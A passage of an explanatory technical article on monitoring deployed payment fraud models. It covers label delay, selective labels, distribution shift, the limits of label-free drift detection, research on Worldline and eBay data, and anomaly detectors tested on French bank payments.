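# Real-time anomaly detection for monitoring deployed AI, with payment fraud detection as the example

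## What it means to monitor a deployed fraud model

Payment fraud detection means picking out the payments that a criminal has made or caused. Banks and payment companies leave much of this work to a fraud model, a machine learning program that learns from past payments and scores how likely each new one is to be fraud. A fraud model can get worse after it goes live, because criminals change their methods, customers change their habits and engineers change the software around it. When that happens, nothing crashes and the model still scores every payment, but more of the scores are wrong.

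*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, uses "monitoring" to mean any measurement of an AI system that is at least partly in operation. In payment fraud detection, the monitor is a separate program that tracks the fraud model's inputs, scores or errors and raises an alarm when they appear to have changed. The main difficulty is that proof of a mistake arrives long after the payment.

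### One payment, from request to label

Suppose a customer presses "pay" for a €60 pair of shoes. The payment company gathers details about the request, such as the amount, the shop, the device and how often the card has paid in the last hour. These are the model's inputs. *How we built it*, an engineer's account of the fraud system at the payment company Stripe, reports that the system uses more than 1,000 such characteristics and decides in under 100 milliseconds.

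The model turns the inputs into a score. In *ARMS* (2020), which describes a system for managing fraud rules, the score lies between 0 and 1 and is typically the probability of fraud given the inputs. If the scores are accurate, about three of every 100 payments that score 0.03 will be fraudulent. Rules then compare the score with a threshold and use other facts about the payment, so a rule may block an unusually large payment even if its score is low.

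When a payment scores above the threshold, the fraud model flags it with an alert. The company may then decline the payment, ask the customer for further authentication or pass it to an analyst. Bank staff may also contact the account owner, which *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes as slow and costly.

The shoe payment gets a low fraud score and goes through. The company can check that decision once the payment has a label, the confirmed answer on whether it was fraud. If the cardholder later disputes the charge as unknown, the label is "fraud". If nobody complains, the company eventually counts the payment as genuine. The wait for a label is called the label delay, and *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives 30 to 180 days as the usual length in fraud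 detection. A declined payment may never get a label, because there is no charge to dispute. Labels are therefore selective, meaning that the model's own decisions determine which payments have them. Worldline's card fraud system has to work with both problems.

### Odd payments and odd models

Anomaly detection means finding observations that depart from what is normal, and it has two uses in payments. A fraud system looks for unusual payments, such as a €3,000 camera bought at four in the morning on a card that has only paid for groceries, and raises an alert about that customer. A monitor looks for unusual behaviour in the fraud model, such as a rise in the share of payments it flags from 0.7% yesterday to 1.5% today. This triggers an alarm about the model or the data it receives.

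A fraud model is meant to detect unusual payments, so it may be working well on a day with many of them. It can also fail while every payment looks ordinary. If another program stops filling in the shop's country, a single payment with a blank field is unremarkable, and the fault is visible only in the number of blanks. Monitors therefore compare groups of payments. The reference window is an earlier stretch of data, and the target window is the most recent one. Each comparison has a false alarm rate, which is how often it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. At a rate of 1%, a monitor that runs every hour will raise a false alarm about once every four days.

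### Precision, recall and the base rate

Precision and recall measure how well a fraud model works. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraud, and recall is the share of fraud that the model flags. Both depend on the chosen score threshold, according to *What are precision and recall?*, a help page from the fraud-prevention vendor Sift. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

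For example, a model might screen 1,000,000 payments, of which 0.2% are fraud, and catch 80% of the fraud while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the genuine payments.

| | Fraud | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,990 | 6,590 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 993,010 | 993,410 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 80%, but precision is 1,600 out of 6,590, or about 24%, so roughly three in four flagged payments are genuine. Precision is this low because the 0.5% error rate applies to genuine payments, which outnumber fraudulent ones 499 to 1. Accuracy is also unhelpful, because this model is correct on about 99.5% of payments, while a model that never flagged anything would be correct on about 99.8%.

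Write p for the fraud rate, r for recall and f for the share of genuine payments that the model wrongly flags. Then

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

The 0.2% fraud rate is high and was chosen to give round numbers. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* puts fraud at 0.014% to 0.016% of card payments by number between 2022 and 2024, for cards issued in the European Economic Area. Fraud is more common in online payments, where Stripe puts it at about 0.1%. At a fraud rate of 0.015%, the model in the table would have a precision of about 2%, so a usable system has to flag far fewer genuine payments. Stripe reports wrongly blocking 0.1% of genuine payments.

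The formula also means that precision can fall because fraud has become rarer. If the fraud rate halves from 0.2% to 0.1%, precision falls from 24% to 14%, even though the model catches the same share of fraud and wrongly flags the same share of genuine payments.

### How the data can change

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. If x is a payment's inputs and y is its label, P(x) describes which payments arrive and how often, and P(y|x) gives the probability that a payment with those inputs is fraudulent.

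In a covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a bank might issue a new card for students, making small late-night purchases more common but no more or less risky. The model's scores may still become less accurate if its training data included few such payments.

In concept drift, P(y|x) changes, so the same payment carries a different risk. For example, 1 in 500 purchases of a €20 gift card from a new device might be fraudulent one month. Criminals then find that gift cards are easy to resell, and the rate rises to 1 in 20, but the model still gives these purchases the old score.

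The fraud rate P(y) can also change while fraudulent and genuine payments each look the same as before, which is called label shift. For example, a large theft of card numbers might double the amount of fraud without changing how criminals spend. Label shift also changes the risk of individual payments. By Bayes' rule, if the fraud rate rises from 0.2% to 0.4%, a payment that had a 10% risk of being fraudulent now has a risk of about 18%. Label shift is therefore a form of concept drift in the strict sense, but it is regular enough to correct with a simple formula.

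Much of the literature calls concept drift "real drift" and covariate shift "virtual drift". The terms are easy to mix up. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) defines both in the standard way but then swaps the examples, giving holiday spending for real drift and new fraud tactics for virtual drift. The two kinds of drift often occur together in practice.

### What an alarm can mean

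Suppose the monitor raises an alarm because the share of flagged payments has doubled since midnight. There are three broad explanations.

- **An attack.** Criminals are trying out stolen cards. The company needs a stricter model: a lower threshold, more authentication and, once labels exist, retraining on the new fraud.
- **A harmless change in customers.** A big sale has started, and people are buying more, and from shops they have not used before. Most of the additional alerts are false, and the company needs a looser model, at least for these purchases, or it will turn good customers away.
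- **A software fault.** An update sends amounts in cents where the model expects euros, so the €60 shoes reach it as €6,000. Someone has to repair the software. Retraining would fit the model to the faulty data, and it would go wrong again as soon as the repair was in place.

A response that suits one cause of the alarm does damage if the cause is different. For example, loosening the model during an attack lets the fraud through. Rao and colleagues treat functionality, operational and security monitoring as separate categories, but this alarm could belong to any of them.

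Knowing the kind of shift helps, but it does not identify the cause. An attack usually causes both concept drift and a change in the inputs. The fault that records cents as euros most visibly changes the inputs, but it also changes how they relate to risk, because a recorded €6,000 now carries the risk of a €60 purchase.

In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) used artificial data streams that changed halfway through to measure the benefit of diagnosing the change correctly. When the rule linking inputs to labels changed, retraining raised accuracy on one stream from 60% to 86%. When only the inputs changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. These streams are much simpler than card payments, but unnecessary retraining would also waste work at a fraud company, where labeling a payment can require an analyst to make a phone call.

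### Why the inputs alone cannot settle it

A short argument shows that even a good monitor cannot, in general, work out the explanation from the payments without waiting for labels.

Suppose a fraud model receives 10,000 payments in one afternoon of a kind it has rarely processed. Each is a €20 payment from a new device to an online game shop. In one scenario, a popular game has just come out, and 1% of the payments are fraud. In another, a gang is spending stolen card numbers at the shop, and 90% are fraud. If the recorded inputs are identical in both scenarios, a monitor that uses only those inputs gives the same output in both. Whether it reports an attack or a harmless change, it is wrong in one of them.

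Adding randomness to the monitor does not help. If it reports an attack with probability q, it does so in both worlds. It therefore gives a false report with probability q in the world without an attack and misses the attack with probability 1 − q in the other. These error probabilities add up to 1 for any q, so the monitor does no better than a coin toss.

Watching the fraud model's scores does not help either, because they are computed from the inputs. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a result of this type for models that rank shares: when only the link between inputs and outcomes changes, no summary of a fixed error predictor's scores beats chance. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) use the same two-world construction in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* and note that more unlabelled inputs only sharpen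 the estimate of P(x), which is the same in both worlds. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved the general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Without assumptions about the model, its accuracy on new data can be worked out only if the old labelled data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine P(y|x) uniquely.

Solozobov confirmed this experimentally on 1.37 million loans by changing the link between features and outcomes while leaving the features alone. Four label-free measures of drift did not change at all. They could not have changed, because none of them used the outcomes, so the result is more a check on the logic than a discovery. Solozobov reports the same limit on a public fraud dataset.

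How much this matters in practice depends on how often fraud changes without changing the inputs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that a label-free monitor can still detect concept drift when the inputs change at the same time, and new kinds of fraud often do change them. In the game shop example, a monitor could correctly flag an unfamiliar kind of payment, but it could not determine whether those payments were fraud. The worse case is a gang whose payments replace genuine ones of the same kind, so that the overall mix stays the same. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) calls such drift impossible to detect without labels.

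To tell the two worlds apart a monitor needs labels, further data or an assumption.

A few labels are enough to distinguish worlds this different. If an analyst reaches ten of the 10,000 cardholders, picked at random, at least five will almost certainly report fraud in the gang's world. In the game's world, the chance of that is less than one in ten million. Precise measurement takes more labels. For the related task of setting a separate confidence threshold for each class, Han and colleagues show that the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many. Waiting for labels to arrive on their own delays detection. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 examples, the monitor detected concept drift exactly 1,000 examples later.

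Further data means facts from outside the payment records, such as the release date of the game or a log of software updates. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) proposes collecting such knowledge in advance. Its example is a web shop's model that predicts which customers will leave. The shop's own advertising brings in younger customers without harming the model, while a rival's advertising draws young customers away and makes the model's predictions wrong. Both events appear as drift in the inputs, so a monitor that only tests for drift treats them alike. Under the proposal, experts first describe how each event should change the data, and the monitor then reports which description fits best. This works only for events that someone has anticipated and that affect the data differently.

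Under an assumption called label shift, a team can estimate the fraud rate without waiting for disputes to label the new payments. The assumption is that fraudulent and genuine payments each look as they did before and only their proportions have changed. The model from the table then still flags 80% of fraud and 0.5% of genuine payments, so if p is the fraud rate, the share of all payments it flags is 0.8p + 0.005(1 − p). If the next million payments produce 8,180 alerts instead of 6,590, solving for p gives 0.4%, double the earlier rate. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) develops this method and shows that the estimate approaches the true rate as the amount of data grows.

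This answer is reliable only if the label shift assumption holds. The 1,590 additional alerts could equally come from covariate shift, with customers making more purchases of a kind that the model has always flagged. The right method would then be to reweight old labelled payments to match the new mix, which would generally give a different result. Garg and colleagues constructed a case in which the same inputs fit both assumptions but the model's error rate differs between them. In that case, a monitor that estimates the error correctly under covariate shift is wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

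## Worldline's card fraud system, where labels come late and only for some payments

The payment processor Worldline worked with researchers in Brussels and Milan on a detailed account of how a card fraud system gets its labels. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues based their model on the system Worldline used day to day and tested it on payments from 2013 to 2015. They explained that most labels arrive late, and that the few early ones are for payments the fraud model had already flagged. Researchers were still struggling with both problems in 2026.

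### Five layers of control

The terminal first checks the PIN (if the card has a chip), the number of attempts, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit. For an online payment, these checks take a few milliseconds. Blocking rules, which investigators write by hand, then deny requests that are clearly fraudulent, such as an internet payment through an unsecured website. The rules are fast because they use only the details of the request, not the card's history. They also have to be very precise, because every false alarm turns away a genuine customer.

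The terminal and the blocking rules act in real time, and only they can stop the payment. The system authorises every payment that passes them, then keeps checking it for fraud. It adds facts about the card's past, such as the average amount spent and the place of the last purchase, and scores the payment in near real time. Some scores come from rules that investigators write. A rule might give 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after the same card was used on another continent. The other scores come from the fraud model, which learns from labelled payments and can combine many details into patterns that no investigator has noticed.

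In the last layer, human investigators work through the alerts offline, phone the cardholders, record which payments were fraud and block any card that a criminal has used. They can add or remove rules, but they cannot edit the fraud model. The company usually retrains the model once a day, when enough new labels have come in.

The fraud model runs after authorisation, so an alert about the €60 shoes comes too late to stop that purchase and can only prevent the next one. Stripe's model, in contrast, runs before the payment goes through. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that check payments both before and after authorisation. The first check has to finish within about 100 milliseconds and favours precision over recall to avoid blocking genuine payments, so the later check has to find much of the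 fraud.

### Fast labels and slow labels

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues call the investigators' answers feedback. One phone call can label several payments, because investigators go through all the recent activity on the card. The other labels depend on cardholders, some of whom dispute a charge after reading their statement, and the paperwork adds further delay. Undisputed payments count as genuine after a set time, such as a month, so unnoticed fraud enters the training data with the wrong label.

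Nguyen and colleagues measured how long a real fraud detection system took to block a card after the first fraud on it. The system had blocked 1% of the defrauded cards after an hour and 30% after a day. Most of the blocks came within a week to ten days. Meanwhile, about 70% of the accounts had at least three more payments within a day of the first fraud.

These delays are shorter than the 30 to 180 days that Solozobov gives for fraud labels because the two measure different things. Investigators can block a card as soon as one fraud on it is discovered. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), which presents a method for training fraud models with few labels, reports that a chargeback, the reversal of a disputed payment, can arrive months later. The measured delays also exclude fraud that nobody discovered.

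A team could estimate the total from the labels that have already arrived. If the bank has blocked 60 of yesterday's defrauded cards, and it usually blocks 30% of such cards within a day, the total should be about 200. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) covers this method and its weaknesses. The method fails if people start to report fraud faster or more slowly. For example, the bank might start sending customers a message about every payment, so that they report 40% of the fraud within a day. The same 60 cards would then mean a total of 150, not 200. The early labels may also be unrepresentative, because people tend to report the most easily spotted frauds first.

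### Why feedback is a biased sample

Investigators check the cards that look riskiest, so the payments they label are very different from ordinary ones. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) describes Worldline data in which about 200,000 payments arrived each day and investigators could check 100 cards. Only 0.13% of all cards were fraudulent, compared with 23% of those the model scored above 0.95 and 62% of those it scored above 0.99. If a model learned only from investigators' feedback, its training data would contain far too much fraud, and the only genuine payments in it would be suspicious ones.

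The fraud model also affects its own future training data. If criminals invent a fraud that the model scores as harmless, no investigator checks it, and the first evidence of the mistake comes from cardholders' disputes. Such mistakes are hard for a monitor to detect quickly, because the early labels come from payments the model had already scored as suspicious.

Checking some payments at random would give a fairer sample, but it leaves fewer phone calls for the riskiest payments. When Carcillo and colleagues spent 5 of the 100 daily checks on random payments, detection was significantly worse than when all 100 went to the riskiest. Precision among the 100 riskiest payments rose by 5.8% when they instead added 1,000 random payments a day to the training data and assumed that all of them were genuine, which required no extra calls. With fraud at 0.2% of payments, only about two of those 1,000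 labels would be wrong.

### Measuring a team that can make 100 checks

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue that a fraud model should be judged on the alerts that investigators have time to check. Alert precision is the share of those alerts that are fraud. Card precision counts cards instead of payments:

card precision = fraudulent cards found / cards checked

If investigators check 100 cards and find fraud on 40, card precision is 0.4. Card precision is usually lower than alert precision, because a card with six fraudulent payments counts six times in alert precision and once in card precision.

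On days with little fraud, even a perfect model can't reach a card precision of 1. If criminals used only 50 cards in a day, the maximum would be 0.5. Dividing a card precision of 0.4 by this maximum gives a normalised card precision of 0.8, which is a fairer measure of the model. However, the company learns the total number of fraudulent cards only when the delayed labels arrive, so a monitor can track plain card precision from day to day but has to wait for the normalised version.

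Monitoring plain card precision can cause false alarms. In the Worldline data, every model's card precision was low in October 2014, when the fewest cards were fraudulent, and peaked in February 2015, when the most were. An alarm triggered by a fall in card precision would have gone off in October simply because there was less fraud to find.

Researchers often compare fraud models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the share of genuine payments wrongly flagged, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen fraud a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine payment, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

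AUC depends on the order of all the payments, but investigators see only the top of the list. Suppose 200,000 payments arrive in a day and 0.2% of them are fraud. A model could rank 8,000 genuine payments above every fraudulent one and still have an AUC of 0.96, but investigators who checked its top 100 payments would find no fraud.

### Experiments on 76.6 million payments

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used two sets of online payments by European cardholders. One covers September 2013 to January 2014 and has 21.8 million payments, of which 0.19% were fraud. The other covers August 2014 to May 2015 and has 54.8 million, of which 0.24% were fraud. They replayed the payments day by day. Each day, each model chose 100 cards to check and got the labels for those cards immediately. All other labels arrived after seven days.

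They mainly studied how to combine the two kinds of labels. The obvious way is to pool them and train one model. They proposed training one model on feedback and another on delayed labels, then averaging the two scores. All the models were random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees. The results for 2014–2015 were as follows.

| Training labels | Alert precision | Card precision | AUC |
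|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and delayed labels, in separate models | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Feedback only | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Every label from the past week, without delay | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Feedback and delayed labels, in one pooled model | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.94 |

Using separate models instead of one pooled model raised alert precision from 0.61 to 0.77. The feedback from 100 cards a day had little influence on the pooled model because there were roughly 185,000 other payments a day. A second experiment supports this explanation. It averaged the same kinds of models in two ways that differed only in the weight given to the feedback model. Alert precision was 0.66 when that weight was one ninth and 0.77 when it was one half.

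The model trained on every label from the past week is an ideal that no company could build, since investigators would have to check each payment immediately. It had the best AUC but much lower alert precision than the feedback model, which had the worst AUC. Feedback is a good sample of the suspicious payments that investigators must choose between, but not of all payments, so it is useful for choosing the next 100 cards to check but unsuitable for estimating how the model performs overall.

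The table also shows roughly how much label delay lowers alert precision. The ideal model and the one with only delayed labels both learned from about a week of fully labelled payments, but the ideal model's week was more recent. Its alert precision was 0.63, compared with 0.57 for the other model. Differences of this size are hard to see on any single day, because daily alert precision had a standard deviation of more than 0.2. The models' rankings over many days did differ significantly, but the test treats the days as independent even though the training data for neighbouring days overlap.

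More feedback improved the results further. In the 2013 data, checking 300 cards a day instead of 100 raised the combined model's normalised card precision from 0.40 to 0.48.

### How much the model lost by standing still

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested whether the payments had drifted by training one model at the start and never updating it. With a label delay of 15 days, its average card precision in 2014–2015 was 0.23. A model retrained every day on delayed labels reached 0.24, and the combination of separate models reached 0.38. In 2013 the figures were 0.20, 0.24 and 0.38. They write at one point that the fixed model did better than the updated one, but their table shows the reverse.

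The fixed model fell behind slowly, and this would have been hard to detect from its results alone. Its card precision had a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.12, so even a 30-day average would have a standard error of about 0.02 if the days were independent. That is twice the gap between the fixed and updated models in 2014–2015.

The researchers also tested abrupt drift by joining payments from two non-consecutive months. In ten such streams, the combined model lost 7.7% of its card precision from the first month to the second, while the model with only delayed labels lost 12.5%. These are relative losses, so a fall of 7.7% would take card precision from 0.40 to about 0.37. Some of each loss may reflect a change in the number of fraudulent cards, so the difference between the two models is better evidence of adaptation than either figure alone.

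### Why reweighting the feedback failed

The standard correction for a biased sample is importance weighting. Each labelled payment receives the weight

w = P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x, y)

where s = 1 means that the payment is in the feedback, x is its inputs and y is its label. Payments with a high chance of selection count for less, so the weighted sample should resemble payments in general. For example, if the feedback covers one payment in 2,000 overall but half of those with a certain risky pattern, each payment with that pattern gets a weight of 0.001.

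Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied such weights to the feedback model. Alert precision fell from 0.73 to 0.68 in 2014–2015 and from 0.73 to 0.59 in 2013. They attribute the drop to the weights giving less influence to riskier payments, which are more likely to be selected and which the model most needs to learn from. As a check, they replaced the feedback with randomly chosen payments of more than €500, so that selection depended only on the amount. Weighting then corrected the bias. The weighted model also used a different type of random forest, which may explain some of the loss in the main experiment.

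Weighting also cannot account for payments that had no chance of being selected. If a team always checks only the 100 riskiest cards, that includes most payments.

### Payments that never get a label

In Worldline's system, a payment that reaches the fraud model has already gone through, so it can eventually get a label. A system that blocks payments doesn't get labels for the ones it blocks. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at the online marketplace eBay, where the training data contained 2.06 million approved payments with labels and 3.91 million payments that an older system had blocked. Fraud models usually learn only from approved payments, which are less risky on the whole than blocked ones.

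The eBay team trained a program to block or pass payments by rewarding good decisions. The reward depended on the label if the payment had originally been approved, and on the score from eBay's newest fraud model if it had been blocked. For these blocked payments, the program earned a reward for blocking those with high scores and passing those with low scores. A large language model wrote the reward formula. The team also supplied the older scores that led to the original blocks, but the formula didn't use them because the language model described them as stale.

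The test covered April to July 2026 and measured precision by the amount of money involved. With the threshold set to catch 80% of fraud by value, the method reached 55.2% precision, compared with 50.4% when it was trained without the blocked payments and 47.1% for eBay's existing model. With the threshold set to catch 90% of fraud, the version trained without blocked payments did better than the version trained with them in three of the four months, but worse over the whole period.

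The test measured these gains only on payments that eBay had let through, because precision and recall require labels. It therefore does not show whether the program was right about the blocked payments. Qu and colleagues warn against treating the rewards as true labels, because the older system may have blocked some payments based on information that the newest model lacks. Precision also varied over time. At 80% recall, the precision of eBay's existing model fell from 61% in April to 19% in May, as the mix of fraud changed.

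It is hard to measure how often past decisions about real customers were wrong, but a simulation can record who is guilty. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyse company data, includes a simulated delivery firm whose risk system warns couriers suspected of stealing orders and deactivates some of them. The system deactivated 203 of the 659 couriers it warned in the first half of the year, and 199 of those were thieves. But 254 of the 456 couriers it never deactivated were thieves too. The AI model GPT-6 Astra built a classifier from this history, counting couriers as thieves if the system had deactivated them or staff had confirmed a theft. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.932 on later data, but only when measured against labels of the same kind. The instructions had recommended these labels, so the problem lies more with the labels than with GPT-6 Astra. A payment company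 takes the same risk if it labels payments as genuine just because they were never caught as fraud.

### Estimating performance before the labels arrive

Missing labels can make a measurement too high or too low, depending on which payments lack them. The example model in the first section caught 1,600 of 2,000 frauds, a recall of 80%. Suppose the company blocks every payment the model flags and later finds out for only 10% of them whether they were fraudulent. It then knows of 160 frauds that the model caught and all 400 that it missed, so measured recall is 160 out of 560, or 29%. Suppose instead that investigators check every flagged payment on the same day, but the company learns of missed frauds only through later disputes. For the first few days it knows of 1,600 caught frauds and no missed ones, and recall appears to be 100%.

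Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, treat late and missing labels in one scheme. For each payment k they define a marker that is 1 if its label is available at time t and 0 otherwise:

O(k, t) = 1 if k + Δ ≤ t and somebody seeks a label for k; otherwise 0

Here k is also the payment's time, and Δ is its label delay. While the marker is 0, the monitor uses the fraud model's own probability in place of the label. For example, a flagged payment with a 30% probability of fraud counts as 0.3 of a correct alert and 0.7 of a false one. If the label "fraud" arrives later, the monitor removes those fractions and counts one correct alert. The monitor gradually gives old payments less weight, so the estimates follow recent performance.

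The method relies on calibrated probabilities, which match how often fraud occurs. The monitor adjusts the model's probabilities using labels that have already arrived. If criminals have since changed their methods, the adjusted probabilities can be wrong in the same way as the fraud model's scores. The problem is worst when the label delay is longer than the period the monitor covers, because the monitor then uses the model's own estimate for every payment in that period and can't check those estimates against actual outcomes.

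Prati and de Faria tested the scheme on 284,807 public card payments. They kept the labels of all payments that their model approved but only 10% of the labels for those it flagged. Recall estimated from only the available labels was 43 percentage points too low. The stand-ins reduced the error to 1 point when labels arrived immediately and to 14 points when they arrived late. Weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of selection kept the error within 1 point in both cases. This weighting worked here, unlike in the Worldline experiment, because every flagged payment had a known 10% chance of a random audit.

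The test was easier than real fraud detection because labels arrived much sooner. The payments span two days, so the simulated delay of about 300 payments corresponds to about three minutes, while real labels take days or months. The model also flagged about a quarter of all payments, more than any team of investigators could handle, and fewer than 1% of the flagged payments were fraud.

The two authors also found that delays are harder to correct for when they differ between fraud and genuine payments. In a simulation where positive labels took longer than negative ones and some labels never came, the stand-ins removed 79% of the error in recall. When every label eventually came, the plain estimate was almost exact and the stand-ins made it worse. Delays for card payments also differ between the two classes, since a phone call can identify fraud within hours, while a payment is usually labelled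 genuine only after weeks without a complaint.

Even with enough labels, the number of false alarms depends on which measure is monitored. Label shift, where only the balance between fraud and genuine payments changes, affects precision but not recall or the share of genuine payments that the model clears. In simulations, Prati and de Faria found that a monitor of these two rates raised no more alarms when only the class balance changed than when nothing changed. A common detector that tracks the overall error rate raised up to 70 percentage points more. However, on electricity and airline data in their original order, the two-rate monitor raised alarms in most runs even without any artificial change, because the data were constantly drifting.

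Old labels alone cannot show how well the model works today. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) extends the argument about two identical-looking worlds to a company that also has every label that has arrived so far. That company must still make an assumption about how fast risk can change.

Deng turns this assumption into a rule for deciding when a company may approve payments without human review. The rule takes an upper estimate of the fraud rate from past random audits and adds an allowance for the age of their labels:

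upper estimate + (allowed increase per hour × average label age in hours) ≤ limit

Suppose the limit is 0.1% fraud, the upper estimate is 0.06% and the allowed increase is 0.005 percentage points an hour. If the labels are five hours old on average, the total is 0.085% and automatic approval may go ahead. If they are ten hours old, the total is 0.11% and the payments go to analysts.

One test used the same two days of public card payments, with simulated audits of 10% of payments and no allowance for changes in risk. The evidence was good enough for automatic decisions 25.4% of the time when labels came immediately, and 2.9% of the time when they came seven hours late. In a separate test with audits of 20% of payments and a three-hour delay, the company could automate 67.4% of decisions if it assumed that risk never changed. This share fell to 5.4% when Deng allowed risk to rise each hour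 by 2.5% of the limit.

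## Anomaly detectors tested on card payments from 2018 and 2020

Fraud labels arrive late and cover only some payments, so a method that could find fraud without them would be valuable. Anomaly detectors seem to offer this, because they learn only what genuine payments usually look like. *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* (Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues, 2023) compared eight anomaly detectors with a model trained on labelled fraud. The trained model did much better than the detectors on payments from the same period as its training data, but it lost most of that advantage on payments made about two years later.

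### How a detector scores one payment

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a payment from the others. Each of its trees starts with a random sample of, say, 256 payments. The program picks an input at random, such as the amount, and a random cut-off between its lowest and highest values. It splits the sample there and repeats the process in each part until every payment is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. An odd payment usually ends up alone after a few cuts. The score of payment x is

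s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n))

Here h(x) is the path length, the number of cuts that x passes through in one tree, with an allowance added if x still shares its group with others at the depth limit. E[h(x)] is the average over all trees, and c(n) is the typical path length for a sample of n payments:

c(n) = 2(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(n − 1)) − 2(n − 1)/n

For n = 256, c(n) is about 10.2. If a €3,000 payment for a camera at four in the morning takes 5 cuts on average to isolate, its score is 2^(−5/10.2), or about 0.71. A grocery payment that takes 12 cuts scores about 0.44.

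A nearest-neighbour detector (KNN) scores a payment by its distance to, for example, the fifth most similar payment in its training data. The inputs first have to be put on a common scale, or the amount in euros would dominate the distance. If the fifth neighbour differs by 2 standard deviations in amount and 1 in time since the last purchase, the distance is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2.

ECOD and COPOD measure how extreme each input is separately. For each input, ECOD finds the share of training payments with a value at least as high, or at least as low, then adds up the negative logarithms of these shares across inputs. If a payment's amount is in the top 0.1% and the card's number of purchases in the past hour is in the top 1%, the total is −ln(0.001) − ln(0.01), or about 11.5, compared with 1.4 for a payment in the middle on both. ECOD computes one total from the upper tails, one from the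 lower tails and one using the tail selected by each input's skew, and keeps the largest. COPOD starts from a copula, a function that links separate distributions into a joint one, but computes a very similar sum. Both methods can fail to flag a payment whose inputs are unusual only in combination.

Reconstruction methods use combinations of inputs. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a payment's inputs into a few numbers and then rebuilds the inputs from them. After training on genuine payments, it should rebuild similar payments well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the anomaly score is the rebuilding error, often the sum of squared differences between the original and rebuilt inputs. The comparison included a related method, NPT-AD, which hides some of a payment's inputs and predicts them.

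The other three detectors learn from an artificial task. GOAD transforms genuine payments in several ways and trains a classifier to recognise which transformation it applied. NeuTraL-AD learns its own transformations, and internal contrastive learning trains a network to match parts of the same payment. If a detector does its task poorly on a new payment, that is evidence that the payment is abnormal.

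### What fraud labels add

A rare payment is not necessarily a risky one. By Bayes' rule, if p is the overall fraud rate, then

odds of fraud given x = p/(1 − p) × P(x | fraud) / P(x | genuine)

An anomaly detector trained on genuine payments learns only about the last term, P(x | genuine). Suppose fraud makes up 0.2% of payments, and expensive cameras bought at four in the morning account for one in 100,000 genuine payments and one in 100,000 fraudulent ones. Because these two rates are equal, such a purchase has the average fraud risk of 0.2%. Gift cards bought from a new device might account for one in 100 genuine payments but one in four fraudulent ones, which makes their risk about 5%. A detector that ranks payments by rarity would put the camera purchase above the gift card purchase, although the gift card purchase is about 24 times as likely to be fraud.

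A supervised model learns from examples of both fraudulent and genuine payments. Thimonier and colleagues used LightGBM, a program for gradient-boosted decision trees. It builds small trees one after another, and each tree adjusts the scores from the earlier ones. If the trees so far give a payment a 10% probability of fraud, the remaining error is 0.9 if the payment is fraudulent and −0.1 if it is genuine. The next tree learns to predict these errors, so the largest corrections go to the payments that the model gets most wrong. This method works well for combinations such as "gift card and new device", but only if they appeared in past fraud.

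### The French bank's payments

The data came from a major French bank and covered 480 million online card payments from 2018 to 2021, with 145 inputs each. Removing cards with fewer than 50 payments and cards on which more than half of the payments were fraud left 192 million payments. Many of the methods could not handle that volume, so the comparison used data from two countries, A with 3 million payments and B with 20 million.

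The bank's records came in two datasets, one for 2018–2019 and one for 2020–2021, which the researchers label 2018 and 2020. They trained every model on 75% of the earlier data and tested it on the other 25% and on all of the later data. They trained LightGBM on both genuine and fraudulent payments, but the detectors only on genuine ones. Training the detectors therefore still required labels, to exclude known fraud.

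The researchers used three measures. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

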